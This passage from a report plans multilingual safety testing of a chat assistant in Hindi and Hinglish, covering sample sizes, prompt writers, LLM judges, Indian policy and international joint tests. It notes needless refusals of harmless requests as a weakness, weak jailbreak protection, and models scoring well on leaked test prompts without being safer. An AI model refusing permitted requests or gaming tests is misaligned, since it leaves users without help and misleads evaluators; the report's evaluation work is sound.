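The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. By the same formula, distinguishing over-refusal rates of 1 and 2 percent takes about 2,300 harmless prompts in each language. With the 199 requests per language that Garg and colleagues used, a test would reliably detect a fall from a 78 percent refusal rate only if the fall were about 12 points or more.

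Testing the same requests in both languages usually reduces the number needed, because a request that is hard in English tends to be hard in Hinglish too. If 1 percent of requests fail in both languages, 1 percent only in English and 3 percent only in Hinglish, about 780 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

Testing four forms of language in ten harm categories, with 300 prompts for each combination, takes 12,000 prompts. The 3,000 prompts per form are enough to compare Hinglish with English overall, but the 300 per form within each category can reliably detect only a larger drop, such as from 98 to 93 percent. Comparing each of the three Hindi forms with English in every category takes 30 comparisons, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The company should use new prompts to retest any category that looks bad before trying to fix it.

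These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but in many large test sets they aren't. If 3,000 prompts consist of 300 requests with ten wordings each, a model that fails on one wording will often fail on the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same request, the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 545 independent ones. A test with no failures would then be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.55 percent, instead of 0.1 percent.

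Errors by an LLM judge matter more when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of safe responses would flag about 30 of 3,000 even if the model never failed, so people need to check every flagged response. They also need to check a random sample of the rest, because a judge that misses failures can give a perfect score to a model that sometimes fails.

### Who should write the prompts

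People who type Hinglish every day should write the Hinglish prompts. If a team writes every prompt in English and then translates it, the English versions will sound more natural, which makes the comparison unfair. Half of the requests should instead be written first in English and half in Hindi or Hinglish, with bilingual speakers producing the other versions. The writers should come from different states and age groups, because spelling, slang and insults vary by state and age.

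Experts can suggest harms to test that ordinary users wouldn't think of. *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024), from the Indian civic-technology group Tattle, describes 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. Experts who were native or fluent Hindi speakers wrote them in online group sessions over two months. For health questions, *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites Samiksha, an evaluation suite created with India's community health workers. The workers explained which terms people use and how long they want answers to be. A translated English test could easily miss such details, or include too few questions about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries.

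A company with millions of users can afford to have test prompts written, judging by what students were paid to write image prompts for Rastogi and colleagues. Each partner university could recruit up to 200 students and 15 supervisors to produce 5,000 prompts over 12 weeks, at an average payment of $120 to $150 per person. If all 215 people were paid $150, the total would be about $32,000, or $6.45 per prompt. At that rate, 3,000 original requests would cost about $19,000, plus the researchers' own time and the cost of translating each request into the other three forms. Chat prompts may cost more or less than image prompts.

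The budget should also include counseling. In Punjab, about 39 percent of the students used the mental health counselor the team paid for. Prompts about weapons and serious computer attacks need different writers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining fluency in the language with technical expertise, and warns against sending such prompts to outside translators or translation services that haven't been vetted.

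The company should keep part of the test set private and replace it regularly. Otherwise, test prompts can end up in training data, and a model can score well on them without being safer on new requests.

### Who should judge the responses

Two native speakers should label each response in a sample without seeing the LLM judge's label, and a third should settle disagreements. The LLM judge can then label the remaining responses if its labels match the speakers' labels closely enough. The company needs to repeat this check for each form of language, because good agreement in Devanagari doesn't show that the judge labels Hinglish accurately.

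A joint test by national AI institutes shows how unreliable LLM judges can be in Hindi. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use tools, and two LLM judges and human annotators decided whether the agent had passed each Hindi task. The better judge disagreed with the annotators 27 percent of the time on fraud and 25 percent on leaks of sensitive information. The other judge, whose developer claimed support only for English, disagreed 44 and 52 percent of the time. Both tended to be more lenient than the annotators. Labeling an agent's actions is harder than labeling a chat response, so LLM judges would probably disagree with people less often on an ordinary refusal test.

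### Sampling real messages without exposing users

Only real messages can show how much traffic is in Hinglish and which topics matter. A random sample of 10,000 would give the Hinglish share to within about one percentage point. The sample has to be random because messages that users report or a filter flags don't represent overall traffic.

The company can measure these shares without having people read the messages. It can run a model on its own systems to label each message by script, language mix and topic, and show staff only totals, with very small groups left out. Anthropic used a similar approach when it had Claude label the values in real conversations. The company should first check the labeling model on messages from volunteers, since the model may mistake romanized Hindi for Hinglish.

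Writing test prompts from real messages is riskier because removing a name doesn't make a message anonymous if it mentions a village, an illness and a family dispute. Reviewers could instead work from messages that users have explicitly donated, and write new requests that keep the tone and spelling habits but change the details. The company should then delete the originals.

### What India requires

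No Indian rule appears to require a chat assistant to pass a safety test in Hindi. In November 2025, a committee appointed by the IT ministry published its AI framework, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. It recommended voluntary measures, though regulators could later make some of them mandatory.

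The recommendations would still help Hindi users. The committee wants companies to publish reports on the risks of their systems in India and to offer complaint channels in several languages. It also wants developers to have access to reliable evaluation datasets. But it doesn't set a minimum number of Hindi prompts or an acceptable failure rate, and its recommendations don't mention Hinglish.

Existing laws on information technology, consumer protection and crime still apply to companies. The committee notes that online platforms' legal immunity for other people's content probably doesn't cover many AI systems that generate content themselves. Companies therefore have a legal reason to test as well as a moral one, since they could be liable for a harmful Hindi answer even though no law requires them to test for one.

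The committee recommends that the IndiaAI Safety Institute test systems, draft standards and represent India abroad, while sector regulators keep the power to enforce the law. Under this plan, the institute could publish a common Hinglish test but couldn't require anyone to use it. The ministry's public *Inspect India Evals* would be a natural place to add the test, since none of its six modules is for Hinglish.

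### The promises from New Delhi

At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian companies, including Sarvam, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The most direct promise on multilingual testing is one of its two pledges, to evaluate models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. Bhatia and colleagues call it a major step but note that it is nonbinding. They worry that companies will treat it as a formality, and want independent tests and detailed results published regularly.

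That worry seems reasonable. Anthropic, for example, reported separate refusal rates for Hindi in April but only combined rates in later system cards. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on a single combined score and recommends reporting results by language, script and type of harm. Publishing the separate numbers would take a company almost no extra work once it has run the test.

The other pledge, on sharing anonymized, aggregated information about how people use AI, could also help (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). If companies reported what shares of use are in Devanagari, romanized Hindi and Hinglish, which OpenAI's report on India left out, outside researchers could weight their test results to match real use.

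### International tests that include Hindi

National AI institutes have run joint tests across languages, but neither of the two most relevant reports lists India as a participant. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on privacy, violent and nonviolent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, and Telugu was the only Indian one. Results in every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of English, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks. The team concluded that literal translation isn't enough and prompts need to be adapted to each culture.

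The institutes added Hindi in their next exercise, the test of agents, in July 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Each language had 156 tasks. In Hindi, a large closed model passed 48 percent of them and a smaller open one passed 26 percent, an average of 37 percent. The English average was about 40 percent, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be due to chance.

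These pass rates are not refusal rates, because some tasks were harmless and required the agent to finish the job safely. An agent could therefore fail by using a tool incorrectly. In one Hindi task, an agent failed because it translated names into English when the tool required an exact match. The smaller model also gave its final answer in Hindi only 71 percent of the time. A company whose assistant books tickets or sends money should run tests like these and count unsafe actions separately from technical failures.

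MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has been working toward a Hindi benchmark for longer. It commissioned the 2,000 prompts from Tattle in 2024 for its safety benchmark, AILuminate. In July 2026, AILuminate covered English, French and Chinese, and Frontier Model Forum still listed Hindi as a planned addition. In March, MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) announced a separate benchmark for culturally specific risks in text and images, with a first release planned for the summer. Both would be voluntary, but a shared Hindi benchmark would let buyers compare products, which a company's private tests can't do.

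### Where to start on a limited budget

Testing should start with single, typed requests in Hinglish, sent to the finished product with its filters on so that the results reflect what users will experience. Typed Hinglish is probably the most common form of Hindi on phones, and there is little public evidence on it. The test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because needless refusals were the clearest weakness in standard Hindi.

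A first round could use 300 harmful requests in each of five categories, such as self-harm, sexual exploitation, weapons, financial fraud, and caste and religious abuse, along with 2,300 harmless requests. Writing all 3,800 in English, Devanagari Hindi and Hinglish would make 11,400 prompts. A single reviewer would need 190 hours to read the responses at one minute each, though an LLM judge that had passed its checks could cut that considerably. If Hinglish did worse than both English and Devanagari, the company could test romanized Hindi without English words to find out whether the script or the mixing was responsible. It could also rerun the failed requests on the model without its filters.

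Tests of voice, longer conversations and honesty can follow, in an order that depends on the product. Developers of a voice assistant for farmers should test speech first, and those building a health service should start with whether the model corrects false beliefs.

The strongest objection to this plan is that attackers look for whichever form of language works, even if few people use it, so a company that tests only the most common forms could miss its weakest point. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for high-priority languages and minimum testing for others, with broader coverage for attacks than for ordinary use.

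For the most dangerous harms, a company can test more languages with few extra prompts, because large failures are easy to find. If a model gives harmful answers to 20 percent of requests in some language, the chance that none of 20 independent requests gets a harmful answer is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. Failure rates in Gujarati and Kannada were about that high in CompositeHarm. Twenty requests in each of ten other Indian languages would add only 200 prompts to the test.
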